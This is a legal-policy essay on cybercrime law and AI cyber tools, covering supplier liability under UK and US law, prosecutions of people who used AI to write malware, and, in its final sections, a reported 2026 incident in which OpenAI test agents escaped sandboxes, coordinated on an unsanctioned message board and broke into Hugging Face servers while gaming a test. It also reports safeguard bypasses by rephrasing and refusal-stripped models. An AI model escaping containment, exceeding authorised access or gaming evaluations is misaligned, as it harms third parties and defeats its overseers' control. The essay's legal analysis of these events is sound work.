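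Informal assurances against prosecution have limited value. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* describes a researcher who admitted to a senior police officer that they had entered a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer said not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers and industry groups replied that a company cannot obtain insurance or instruct its staff on that basis. The Home Office published guidance inviting people to report flaws in its systems, but they could still be prosecuted for finding them, according to The Record's *UK Home Office's new vulnerability reporting mechanism leaves researchers open to prosecution*.

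Defenders of the present law argue that hardly any good-faith researchers have been convicted. This appears to be right for tool offences, since the well-documented British defendants had all taken part in attacks or supplied people they knew to be criminals. The claim is too strong for unauthorised access. In 2005 a London court fined Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, £400. He had donated to a tsunami appeal through its website, begun to suspect the site was fake, and tried a web address that would have reached files outside its public folder. In January 2024 a court in Jülich, Germany, fined a programmer €3,000 for using a password found in a company's software to open its database, although the programmer had reported the flaw.

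A low number of convictions could mean that prosecutors use their discretion well, or that cautious researchers avoid anything that might lead to a charge. The 2023 survey weakly supports the second explanation for access, but nobody has surveyed people who write security tools.

### The philosophical objection

Some legal scholars object to possession offences whether or not they discourage useful work. Markus Dubber argued in *Policing Possession* (2001) that American possession offences had taken over the role of vagrancy laws, by giving police an easy way to remove people they considered dangerous. Andrew Ashworth, in *The Unfairness of Risk-Based Possession Offences* (2011), asked whether the state can fairly punish people because of what might later happen with something they hold. Together, their objections make an argument that runs roughly as follows:

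1. The state should punish people only for wrongful conduct, which they could have chosen to avoid.
2. Possession is a state of affairs, not conduct. Someone asleep in bed still possesses the crowbar in the garage.
3. Possession harms nobody by itself. Harm follows only if the holder, or someone else, later decides to use the thing.
4. People can decide against committing a crime, so the state should not treat a future decision as already made.
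5. A possession offence therefore punishes people for seeming dangerous.

The argument has less force against section 3A than against a possession ban. The second premise largely does not apply to the section, because making, supplying and obtaining a program are all acts. The intent requirement also weakens the fourth premise, because a hacker who downloads a program for a planned break-in has already decided to commit the crime. But unlike the German offence, section 3A has no exception for people who change their minds, so a hacker who deletes the program an hour later is still guilty.

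An intent requirement does not help a supplier charged on the basis of belief under section 3A(2) of the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Such a supplier has not decided on a crime, and the harm depends entirely on someone else's decision. English law does sometimes punish people for helping with crimes they do not want. Section 45 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 makes it an offence to do something that could assist a crime while believing that the crime *will* happen and that the act will assist it, but section 50 gives a defence to people who prove that they acted reasonably. Section 3A(2) requires only a belief that criminal use is *likely* and has no reasonableness defence, so it is harsher on software suppliers than the general law is on people who assist crime. Parliament could give suppliers the same defence by copying section 50 into it.

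Dubber's complaint about policing also applies to laws that require intent, because police can arrest people on much less evidence than a jury needs to convict them, as the Kansas arrest over a new sledge hammer showed. Such a law can protect security testers from conviction, but police can still search them and keep their computers for months.

### The American policy and the Portuguese exemption

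In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under section 1030, the main federal hacking statute, for good-faith security research. Its definition of such research closely follows a US copyright exemption that CyberUp Campaign and techUK quote. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make such systems safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from a system's owners is not acting in good faith.

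The policy protects researchers less than a statutory defence would. Prosecutors decide whether it applies, and defendants cannot enforce it in court. It does not bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing, and Rapid7 says private lawsuits and threats make up the vast majority of legal action against researchers under the statute. It also does not cover the separate federal laws on phone-altering software and interception devices, which deal most directly with tools.

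Portugal's Decree-Law 125/2025, of December 2025, exempts researchers from punishment for unauthorised access and interception on strict conditions. According to the CyberUp Campaign, their sole purpose must be to identify vulnerabilities and contribute to cybersecurity. They must also report what they find promptly to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, do no more than necessary, and avoid methods such as phishing, denial-of-service attacks and installing malware. Because the exemption is law, a court can apply it even if a prosecutor disagrees. The conditions suit someone who has examined a particular system but fit the publisher of a scanner poorly, since the publisher may have no flaw to report and no owner to inform.

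A duty to report flaws causes difficulties even for legitimate security researchers. Rapid7 asked what happens to researchers who look for a flaw and do not find one. If the legal defence depends on having disclosed something, these researchers lose their protection because they have nothing to disclose.

### The promised British defence

Britain has moved more slowly. Patrick Vallance recommended a public interest defence in March 2023, when he was the government's chief scientific adviser. In January 2025, as science minister, he rejected amendments to the Act, saying they could create a loophole for cyber criminals, according to Computer Weekly. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a defence with safeguards in December 2025. During debate on another bill in February 2026, the opposition proposed only a review of whether a defence was needed. The review would have covered only unauthorised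 access, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026).

In May 2026 the government announced that a National Security Bill would reform the Computer Misuse Act and said it would introduce the bill that year. Martin (2026) reports in *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* that by 26 November the bill was not expected until 2027. The government has still not published a draft, so nobody outside it can say for certain who will have to prove what, or whether the defence will extend to section 3A.

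The Record learned the outline of the proposed defence from people briefed by officials. The defence would apply only to researchers prosecuted for scanning internet-connected systems, and they would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw. They could not check whether the flaw was real, although system owners often demand proof before acting. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council could use the defence, which is about 300 people, or 0.4 per cent of the sector's workforce. They would have to do the tests themselves instead of directing junior staff or automated tools. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, said that tying protection to professional status would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

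A defence this narrow would not help people prosecuted under section 3A, because it would cover scanning but not publishing a scanner. It would also have been little help to Cuthbert, who was testing one website, not surveying the internet. The government reasonably worries that criminals would use a broader defence as cover, since sellers of hacking tools have often claimed to serve honest customers. But prosecutors have usually answered such claims with the sellers' own messages and adverts, and they could use similar evidence against a dishonest researcher.

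The draft amendments in CyberUp's 2026 submission show why the burden of proof matters to researchers. One would change the definition of unauthorised access to exclude cases where the researcher reasonably believed that the owner would have consented. The prosecution already has to prove that access was unauthorised, so it would presumably have to prove that the researcher did not reasonably believe this. The other would create a defence for acts that were necessary to detect or prevent crime, or justified in the public interest, but would require the defendant "to prove" it. English courts normally take such wording to mean that defendants must show their account is more likely than not to be true, although they sometimes require only enough evidence to raise the issue.

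The proposed defence covers sections 1 and 3, on unauthorised access and impairment, but not section 3A. It could still help suppliers indirectly, because a conviction under section 3A(2) requires proof that the supplier believed users would probably commit an offence under another section. If the law no longer punished good-faith researchers for access, a supplier who expected mainly such researchers to use a tool would not have that belief. The defence would not help a researcher who publishes attack code for an unfixed flaw and believes that criminals will probably use it too.

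## How do these laws apply to AI cyber tools?

People who use AI to hack or write malware break the same laws as people who do it without AI, and prosecutors have charged them with ordinary offences. The law is less clear for people who supply the AI. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model to the public can be sure that a few of its users are criminals, and section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act doesn't make clear whether that is enough to make the supplier guilty. American law protects such a supplier much better.

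### How an AI model differs from a lockpick or a scanner

The maker of a lockpick or a network scanner decides what the tool will do, but a general AI model does whatever its users ask, within the limits of its ability and any refusals its developer has trained into it. The same model can draft a landlord's letter for one user, look for bugs in a bank's software for another and write an attack program for a third. A court applying a design test would therefore find nothing wrong with the model, even if it could write better malware than the kits sold to criminals.

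The harmful function also appears only when somebody requests it. A ransomware kit can lock a victim's files from the day its author finishes it, but ransomware from a model does not exist until a user asks for it, and the next user who asks will probably get a different program. When a company signs up a customer, there is no attack program yet for anyone at the company to know about, and once there is one, the customer usually sees it before any employee does.

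Conversation logs can greatly help prosecutors prove intent. A burglar seldom tells the shopkeeper what a tool is for, but someone who wants working code has to describe what the code should do and often which system it should work on. A company that runs the model on its own computers can keep a record of that description.

Users can still lie about why they want the code. *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) describes a man who told Google's AI agent that he was an authorised penetration tester, then used it to build a small network of hijacked computers. A log of such a conversation records only the purpose the user claimed. The lie can still help the prosecution, because unauthorised access is a crime only if the person knew it was unauthorised, and someone who invents a client's permission evidently knew that permission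 mattered.

### Four suppliers under section 3A

Section 3A makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply an article intending it to be used for computer crime, or to supply one believing that criminal use is likely. "Article" is broad enough to include a model's parameters and the code it writes. Prosecutors use five questions to decide whether criminal use was likely, and none of them mentions AI. They last updated this guidance in August 2023, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Prosecution guidance search*, before AI agents were in common use.

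A company that sells the public access to a general hosted model doesn't intend anyone to commit a crime, so its guilt would depend on what it believed. The answers to the prosecutors' questions mostly favour the company, because it did not develop the model for crime, sells it openly and has many lawful customers. The question about installed copies doesn't fit well, since customers don't install anything.

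The company can't plausibly deny knowing about misuse in general. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes operations that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said it had disrupted, including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits. Stopping such customers is good evidence that a company does not want their business. The legal danger comes from keeping them after identifying them. If a company's investigators conclude that an account belongs to a ransomware gang, and managers leave it open because it pays well, the company is supplying somebody it believes to be a criminal.

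Even then, prosecutors would have to show that the company supplied an article. The model never leaves the company's computers, so customers use it without receiving a copy, as Adam Mudd's customers did with his booter. No court has decided whether that counts as supply. Prosecutors could point to the code that the model writes, since the customer does receive that, but they would need to prove what somebody at the company believed about code that no employee had read. English law usually looks for the state of mind of a company's senior people, so it usually wouldn't be enough that an automatic filter had marked a request as suspicious. Managers who knew that the filter was marking thousands of requests, and told engineers to let them all through, would be easier to convict.

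**A more permissive version for vetted defenders.** Some companies offer security professionals a version that refuses fewer requests. Supplying it is legally safer than supplying the public version, even though it will write working attack code. The prosecutors' example of careful supply is a "closed and vetted list of IT security professionals", and checking customers shows that the supplier thought about who would use the model. The supplier loses that protection for any customer it keeps supplying after discovering that they lied.

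**An open-weight model altered to stop refusing.** Anyone can download an open-weight model, retrain it so that it no longer refuses requests, and post the result. Adapting an article is an offence only if the person intends it to be used for computer crime, and removing refusals is weak evidence of that intent. Refusals also frustrate security testers, and removing them affects requests about drugs, weapons and violent fiction as much as those about hacking. For the same reason, prosecutors in a country that uses the Budapest Convention's test would struggle to show that the person had adapted the model "primarily" for computer crime. The evidence would be stronger if the person had retrained the model on malware and recommended it for getting past antivirus products.

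The publisher could still be guilty of supplying the model in the belief that criminal use is likely. Posting it openly counts against them, as does any knowledge of who wants such models. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, analysed 163 conversations on cybercrime forums from January to July 2025 and found that participants liked open models because they had fewer restrictions and ran privately on the user's own machine. But the publisher has no logs and will never learn that a particular user is a criminal. A company that monitors its customers is therefore more likely to acquire the belief that the offence requires than a person who posts a model openly, although only the company can cut a criminal off.

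The original developer is further from liability, because it released a model with refusals that somebody else removed. Prosecutors would have to argue that the developer also supplied the altered version, or that it believed criminals would probably use the original.

**A chatbot advertised to criminals.** If a seller advertises a chatbot that promises undetectable malware, the advertisement provides the evidence of intent. This is true even if the product is only a mainstream model with a prompt that gets round its refusals, as forum members said of WormGPT and GhostGPT, because the seller is still supplying a program and intends customers to commit crimes with it.

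Dupont and colleagues counted 27 criminal AI products in 50 conversations, but only six came up more than twice, and experienced members dismissed several as scams. A seller who knows that a chatbot is useless doesn't intend or expect anyone to hack with it, and is probably guilty of defrauding criminals instead.

| Supplier | In the supplier's favour | Against the supplier | Probable position under section 3A |
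|---|---|---|---|
| General hosted model | Mostly lawful use, open sale, ability to close accounts | Certainty that some customers are criminals | Innocent, unless it keeps serving customers it believes are criminals |
| Version for vetted defenders | Checks on each customer | A model that readily writes attack code | Innocent, with the same exception |
| Altered open-weight model | Lawful reasons for removing refusals, no knowledge of individual users | Open posting, any mention of hacking in the description | Uncertain; depends on what the publisher believed |
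| Chatbot advertised to criminals | Little, unless it is a fake | The advertisements | Guilty of supplying with intent |

### When is criminal use "likely"?

The answer for the first three suppliers depends partly on whether "article" means each copy of a program or the program as a whole, which the Act leaves open. For a popular AI model, the two readings give very different results. If one copy in a thousand goes to a criminal, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that any given copy goes to someone who isn't one. But if a million people have copies, the chance that none of them is a criminal is 0.999 to the power of a million, which is practically zero.

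The table applies the same calculation to each supplier. The numbers are invented, and "user" means anyone with a copy or an account.

| Supplier | Users | Share who are criminals | Expected number of criminals | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version for vetted defenders | 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| General hosted model | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | Practically 100% |
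| Altered open-weight model | 20,000 | 1 in 20 | 1,000 | Practically 100% |
| Chatbot advertised to criminals | 500 | 9 in 10 | 450 | Practically 100% |

If "likely" refers to the model as a whole, the general hosted model is in the same position as the criminal chatbot, and more than twice as many criminals use it. If the word refers to each user's copy or account, only the criminal chatbot exceeds the Home Office's 50 per cent threshold.

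The wording of section 3A gives some support to both readings. The Act says that "article" includes "any program", and in ordinary speech a program is one thing, however many copies exist. The article also need only be likely to be used in "an offence", so one crime is enough. However, the offence is supplying an article, and each person receives one copy. If a hardware shop sells a thousand crowbars, nobody would say that a particular customer's crowbar is likely to be used in a burglary because one of the other 999 will be.

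Treating each copy as the article fits the prosecutors' guidance much better. Under the guidance, a large number of installed copies is a sign of innocence. If the article were the program as a whole, that number would count against the supplier, because every extra user would raise the chance of a crime. English courts also try to avoid absurd results, such as criminalising the publishers of almost any popular software, and they tend to resolve a real doubt about the meaning of a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

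The reading by copies fits a hosted model poorly, because one model may serve a million customers. Taken literally, it treats the model as a single article, and with that many customers the article is certain to be used for crime. A court could avoid this by treating each customer's access, or each piece of code the model writes, as the thing supplied.

The logs become relevant again when individual pieces of code are considered. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 criminals among the hosted model's million users ask for a program that locks files and hides from antivirus products, and that 200 honest researchers ask for the same thing. Criminals are 0.1 per cent of the customers but 71 per cent of the people making that request. An employee who worked this out would have good reason to believe that the next such program was likely to be used in a crime. A company that never counted would have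 no such belief, unless a jury decided that it had deliberately avoided finding out.

The 50 per cent figure is uncertain because it isn't in the Act. In child protection cases, English courts have read "likely" as a real possibility that nobody could sensibly ignore, which is a much lower standard. Under that reading, posting the altered open-weight model, with one criminal in every 20 users, could well be illegal.

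### Helping other people's crimes in the United States

An American prosecutor who charged an AI supplier over a customer's hacking would usually have to prove conspiracy or aiding and abetting, as in the cases against sellers of remote access programs. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, explains that aiding and abetting requires a deliberate act to further the crime and a wish for it to succeed. Believing that a crime is likely does not meet this standard, though it can be enough under section 3A.

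In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a mail-order pharmacy could be convicted because it had made a small-town doctor's illegal enterprise its own. The pharmacy sold him between 5,000 and 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month. The average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, so he was buying at least 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, although the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier.

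In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, victims of an ISIS attack sued social media companies for helping the terrorists. They said the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had failed to remove the group. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated ISIS supporters like their billion other users and had at most "stood back and watched".

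Two years later the Court applied the same principle to sellers of goods. Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers for aiding illegal sales to drug cartels, and the Court dismissed the suit, again unanimously. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces Justice Kagan's explanation that an ordinary merchant is not responsible for every criminal misuse of the goods, even if the merchant knows it will happen "in some fraction of cases". Under American law, then, someone who sells a million copies of a tool does not become an accomplice just because some buyer is nearly certain to commit a crime with it.

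An AI company with customer accounts is more like an internet provider than a gun manufacturer, because an internet provider continues to serve people after learning what they do. *Cox v. Sony*, decided in March 2026, concerned an internet provider. In 2013 and 2014, record companies sent Cox more than 163,000 notices of alleged copyright infringement by its subscribers. In that time, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

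The Supreme Court unanimously decided in Cox's favour. It held that Cox had neither induced its users to infringe copyright nor provided a service tailored to infringement (SCOTUSblog, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*). *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) stresses the breadth of the majority opinion, in which seven justices said that a copyright owner can prove the necessary intent only in one of those two ways, and that a service is tailored to infringement only if it has no substantial lawful use.

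Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win but objected to this limit. They would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting as a third basis for liability, under which a court can sometimes infer intent when a defendant knows a result is substantially certain and goes ahead anyway. Ochoa also criticises the majority for treating a continuing service like a product. Sony, which sold video recorders in the 1970s, could not know which buyers would infringe copyright, but an internet provider can find out which subscribers do.

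*Cox* is a civil copyright case, so it does not define criminal liability. Still, it would be strange if a company could be convicted of a crime for help that did not even make it liable for damages. It could also matter that Cox carried its subscribers' data, whereas an AI model may write the attack program itself. Writing the program is more help than providing a connection, but prosecutors would still have to prove that the company wanted the attack to succeed.

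Just Security compares two criminal cases to show how these laws might apply to AI cyber tools. The managers of Backpage, a website for classified adverts, had staff rewrite prostitution adverts to disguise what they were selling, and taught advertisers how to get past the site's own rules. Two managers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others. FedEx shipped drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but gave them the same service as its other customers. The Justice Department dropped that prosecution four days into the trial. A general hosted model is much closer to FedEx, while a chatbot with instructions for evading antivirus products is closer to Backpage.

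People who post altered open-weight models can also take confidence from an August 2025 speech by Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division. He said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime", and that people who develop neutral tools should generally not be held responsible for others' misuse of them. The speech was about cryptocurrency, and a later official could take a different view.

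A supplier could in theory be guilty of recklessness without wanting a crime to happen. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after a Pinto's fuel tank caught fire and three people died, but the jury acquitted the company. According to Just Security, the risk to AI developers is currently low. It would rise for a developer who received repeated, credible warnings of a specific and serious danger and chose not to use safeguards widely known to work.

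### People prosecuted for hacking with AI

The law is simpler for users because, as Fiorinelli and Zucca (2025) note in *Regulating AI to Combat Tech-Crimes*, a cyberattack is normally a crime whatever technology the attacker uses. In Britain, a person who gets a model to write ransomware and intends to use it has either made or obtained an article for use in computer crime, and section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act covers both.

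Nobody can say how many such prosecutions there have been. Maras notes in *AI crime* that there is no standard system for recording crimes involving AI, so the evidence consists of individual cases that governments or journalists have publicised. Several of the best-known cases are Japanese.

Ryuki Hayashi, an unemployed 25-year-old from Kawasaki, made a ransomware program at home in March 2023. *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI* (Protos) reports that he got past generative AI systems' safeguards by repeatedly rephrasing his requests, and that he said the work took less than six hours. He also used illegal source code, so the AI did not supply the whole program. The Tokyo District Court convicted him in October 2024. *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware* (Dissent, 2024) reports that prosecutors asked for four years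 in prison and the court sentenced him to three, suspended for four years.

Hayashi's use of AI did not change the type of charge. *Man in Japan arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (The Star, 2024) reported that police arrested him for making electronic records containing unauthorised commands, Japan's ordinary malware offence. The maximum sentence is longer for creating a program than for obtaining one. A user who makes a single request and receives a finished program has arguably obtained it, but Hayashi had combined several pieces, and the court treated him as the program's creator. Prosecutors requested four years, more than the three-year maximum for creating malware, so the case presumably included other charges.

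Hayashi's own statements largely proved his intent. He admitted the allegations and, according to Arab News Japan, told police that he wanted to "earn easy money" and thought he "could do anything" with AI. Without the admission, prosecutors could have relied on the program, which was designed to lock files and demand cryptocurrency. They could also have used his rephrased requests, which suggest that he knew the systems were supposed to refuse. Those requests would not have been conclusive, because researchers who test safeguards also rephrase requests.

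The later cases involve teenagers. In February 2025, Japanese newspapers reported that Tokyo police had arrested three boys aged 14 to 16, who were accused of logging in to the phone company Rakuten Mobile with other people's passwords and opening lines in their names. They had allegedly used ChatGPT to improve their program. In July 2026, IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* described a boy accused of using ChatGPT to develop software for an attack on the anime streaming service Bandai Channel. He was accused of business obstruction, an accusation he could have faced even if he had written all the code himself.

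Neither the charges nor the reported sentence in these cases depended on the use of AI, but some legislators want AI use to increase sentences. Fiorinelli and Zucca discuss an Italian bill, since enacted, that makes AI an aggravating factor for crimes in general if it was used as a deceitful means, hindered the victim's or the authorities' defence, or made the consequences worse. Lisa Monaco, then US Deputy Attorney General, proposed a similar approach in 2024. Hayashi might not have received a longer sentence under the Italian rule, since he was convicted of creating a program and not of harming anyone with it.

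The Crown Prosecution Service tells British prosecutors to consider how sophisticated an offence was when deciding whether a prosecution is in the public interest. Polished code used to suggest years of practice and careful planning, but a beginner can now get it from an AI tool in an afternoon. Prosecutors who treat it as a sign of an experienced criminal could overestimate a 15-year-old's guilt.

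### How criminals view the logs

The forum study gives some idea of whether the risk of leaving evidence affects what criminals do. Dupont and colleagues kept 163 threads, containing 2,264 messages, from the 12,707 that an AI search found on forums monitored by a security company. Most of the interest was in the same products that the general public uses. Of the 61 conversations about lawful AI tools, 32 mentioned ChatGPT, 17 DeepSeek and 12 Claude.

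Participants who discussed the matter agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate with the police. One advised others to remove even folder names from their questions and to treat every new chat as a visit to an investigator's office. Another said that DeepSeek would write exploits for anyone who claimed to have a company's written permission. A careful criminal's chat log may therefore look much like a legitimate tester's, and careless criminals are the most likely to leave proof of their purpose.

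Concerns about being traced made up only 3.2 per cent of the themes the researchers recorded, while ways around safeguards made up 12.8 per cent. Some participants preferred to run open models on their own computers for privacy, but others thought these models far too weak for serious work. One estimated that they offered less than 1 per cent of what the commercial services did.

The study's evidence is limited because some posts probably came from undercover analysts, and skilled criminals have reason to keep their best methods to themselves. Its conclusion that criminal use of AI was still experimental applies only to the first half of 2025. By September 2026, Otto was reporting that AI had removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers once had. If open models have improved in the same way, criminals have less reason to tolerate services that log their requests.

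## Who has the intent when an AI agent hacks?

When Ryuki Hayashi made ransomware with the help of AI, he had the criminal purpose and the AI supplied some of the code. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers although nobody had told them to. The main US hacking statute punishes people who intend to get into a computer without permission, and in this case there may be no such person. California has sued OpenAI under civil laws that require less than that.

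### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models had fewer safeguards than the public versions because staff wanted to measure their full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access.

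The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in the program that supplied the sandboxes with software. They found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online, combined them with flaws in the company's systems, and got into its production servers between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's technical report states that agents ran code on 41 of those servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of internal data.

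METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices for only six days. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes shared a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

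The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Most of the agents had already got the hidden answer by cheating, but their messages show they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. They kept attacking Hugging Face to find a way to pass that check. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

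Some agents wrote in their reasoning that they might lack permission. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" but added that the goal was a solution. Another wrote that "we should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. If a human security tester had written these notes, a prosecutor would have strong evidence that the tester knew the access was unauthorised.

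### What OpenAI's staff knew

The humans had several warnings before the break-in, but none was about an attack on Hugging Face's servers. The table is based on OpenAI's own account.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Left notes for one another and reached the internet | One team saw some of both in late May |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network during an ExploitGym test | After an alert, staff linked the scan to the test and found the message board, but advised that the test need not stop |
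| 4 to 5 July | Crashed the software supply program, which they had taken over | Staff took it offline, removed the agents' credentials and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 to 13 July | Escaped again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI had not yet noticed |
| 19 to 20 July | Took over a group of OpenAI's research computers | Staff noticed, then linked the activity to Hugging Face |

OpenAI calls the agents' actions "unintended" and concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. It also says the leaders who handled the July outage did not appreciate the significance of the message board. Different employees therefore knew different parts of what had happened.

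### Incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review records of its own security tests. It found that Claude models had got into the production systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a legal briefing, reports that Anthropic blamed a configuration mistake that left some test environments connected to the internet, although the models were told they were not. Intent is even harder to find here than at OpenAI, because the staff apparently believed that the models could not reach anyone.

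The charity Irreplaceable Education Fund, with Public Citizen and two other groups, filed *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against five AI companies. The complaint cites press reports of further incidents. According to these reports, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and another got past a paywall to reach Georgia vote counts. OpenAI agents reportedly entered an Australian government health database and tried to hack a University of New Mexico digital library. Some of these incidents may not be hacking, since sending a false tip needs no unauthorised access.

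### Why prosecutors can't charge the agent

US federal criminal law applies to persons, meaning individuals and organisations such as companies. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that the law treats an AI system as property, like an animal or a machine. The system has no rights or duties and can't be sued or prosecuted. A court could read an agent's note that it lacked permission as evidence of how the system worked, but not as proof of a guilty mind.

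Prosecutors can charge the company, since an American company is generally responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. But an agent is not an employee, so prosecutors would normally need to find a person at OpenAI who had the state of mind the offence requires.

Two legal doctrines might help establish who has the intent. Under the innocent-agent doctrine, someone who uses a blameless person to commit a crime is guilty of it, as when an adult sends a six-year-old through a window to steal a purse. This could cover a hacker who sends an AI agent into a bank's network, but nobody sent OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face. Some courts also combine what different employees knew when deciding what a company knew. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, which had failed to report large cash transactions, a federal appeals court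 allowed the jury to do this. This approach might help prove that OpenAI knew its agents were escaping, but combining employees' knowledge does not create an intention that none of them had.

Prosecutors might also blame whoever was closest to the incident. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver. The equivalent at OpenAI might be the person on call on 27 June, who did not design the sandbox or decide to remove the safeguards.

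### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the usual name for section 1030, the main federal hacking statute. Its offences most relevant to a break-in require the following:

- **Obtaining information:** intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation.
- **Fraud:** knowingly accessing one without authorisation, with intent to defraud.
- **Damage by code:** knowingly sending a program or command, and intending it to cause damage.
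- **Reckless damage:** intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and recklessly causing damage as a result.

Cohen and colleagues think there is a plausible case for reckless damage against a company in OpenAI's position. They argue that giving a highly capable model hacking tasks, with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet, could amount to disregarding a known risk. However, recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the prosecution must still prove that the defendant intentionally accessed the computer. OpenAI's staff intended the agents to attack software inside the test.

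The briefing relies on two earlier cases. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the defendant was Robert Morris, a graduate student who had released a program that copied itself across university, government and military networks. He had not meant to crash the computers, but many of them crashed. The appeal court upheld his conviction because the prosecution had to prove only that he intended the access, not the damage. Morris had written the program to get into other people's computers. Under the court's reasoning, he would not have been guilty if he had been studying it on a closed laboratory network and it had escaped through an unknown flaw.

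In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a car owner sued over a remote software update that caused unintended damage to the car. A federal court in Georgia, deciding only whether the claim could go ahead, found that the owner had adequately alleged the intent the Act requires. Porsche had sent the update on purpose, just as Morris had released his program. Both cases support a claim of intent against a company that sends an agent into someone's computer and does not expect the harm, but neither concerned a defendant who did not expect the access itself.

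Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), another law firm's briefing, is more doubtful about criminal liability. It distinguishes three situations. A user who tells an agent to hack is the hacker. If a user gives a vague goal, such as finding out a competitor's prices, the case may depend on whether a break-in was foreseeable. If the agent does something nobody anticipated, the firm thinks intent becomes substantially harder to prove, unless the operator ignored warnings or disabled safety controls.

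OpenAI had turned off controls and received warnings, so it is not clearly in the last group. A jury could infer from those facts what somebody intended, but they are better evidence of carelessness than of a wish to enter Hugging Face. Under *Sandstrom v. Montana*, a judge can't instruct jurors to presume that people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts.

Prosecutors might argue instead that staff were wilfully blind. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that this requires a person to believe a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The staff who received the June alert investigated it and underestimated what they found, which looks like bad judgement. A manager who switched off alerts because they kept interrupting the tests would have a much weaker defence. Even then, wilful blindness might not be enough, because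 it normally substitutes for knowledge, and the offence of obtaining information requires intentional access.

Intent is easier to prove once somebody has told a company to stop. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, an AI browser that shopped on Amazon using customers' own logins. A judge granted a preliminary injunction, relying heavily on allegations that the access had continued after Amazon withdrew permission. The order was on hold in July 2026 while the Ninth Circuit considered an appeal. Perplexity's staff knew which website their product was visiting. OpenAI would be in a similar position if Hugging Face had identified OpenAI's agents on 11 July and asked the company to stop them, and OpenAI had ignored the request.

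Hugging Face could sue under the Act too, but it would face much the same difficulty, because the right to sue depends on a violation of the statute. An executive order of June 2026 told the Attorney General to prioritise cases involving AI, but it did not change what prosecutors must prove. British prosecutors would face a similar difficulty under the Computer Misuse Act, because its main access offence requires a person who intends to get access and knows it is unauthorised.

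Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision to reduce safeguards. The record can show that staff took the danger seriously and relied on a sandbox they thought was secure. But it can also prove that they knew about the danger, so it helps a company only if the precautions were reasonable.

### Using the agent's goals as evidence

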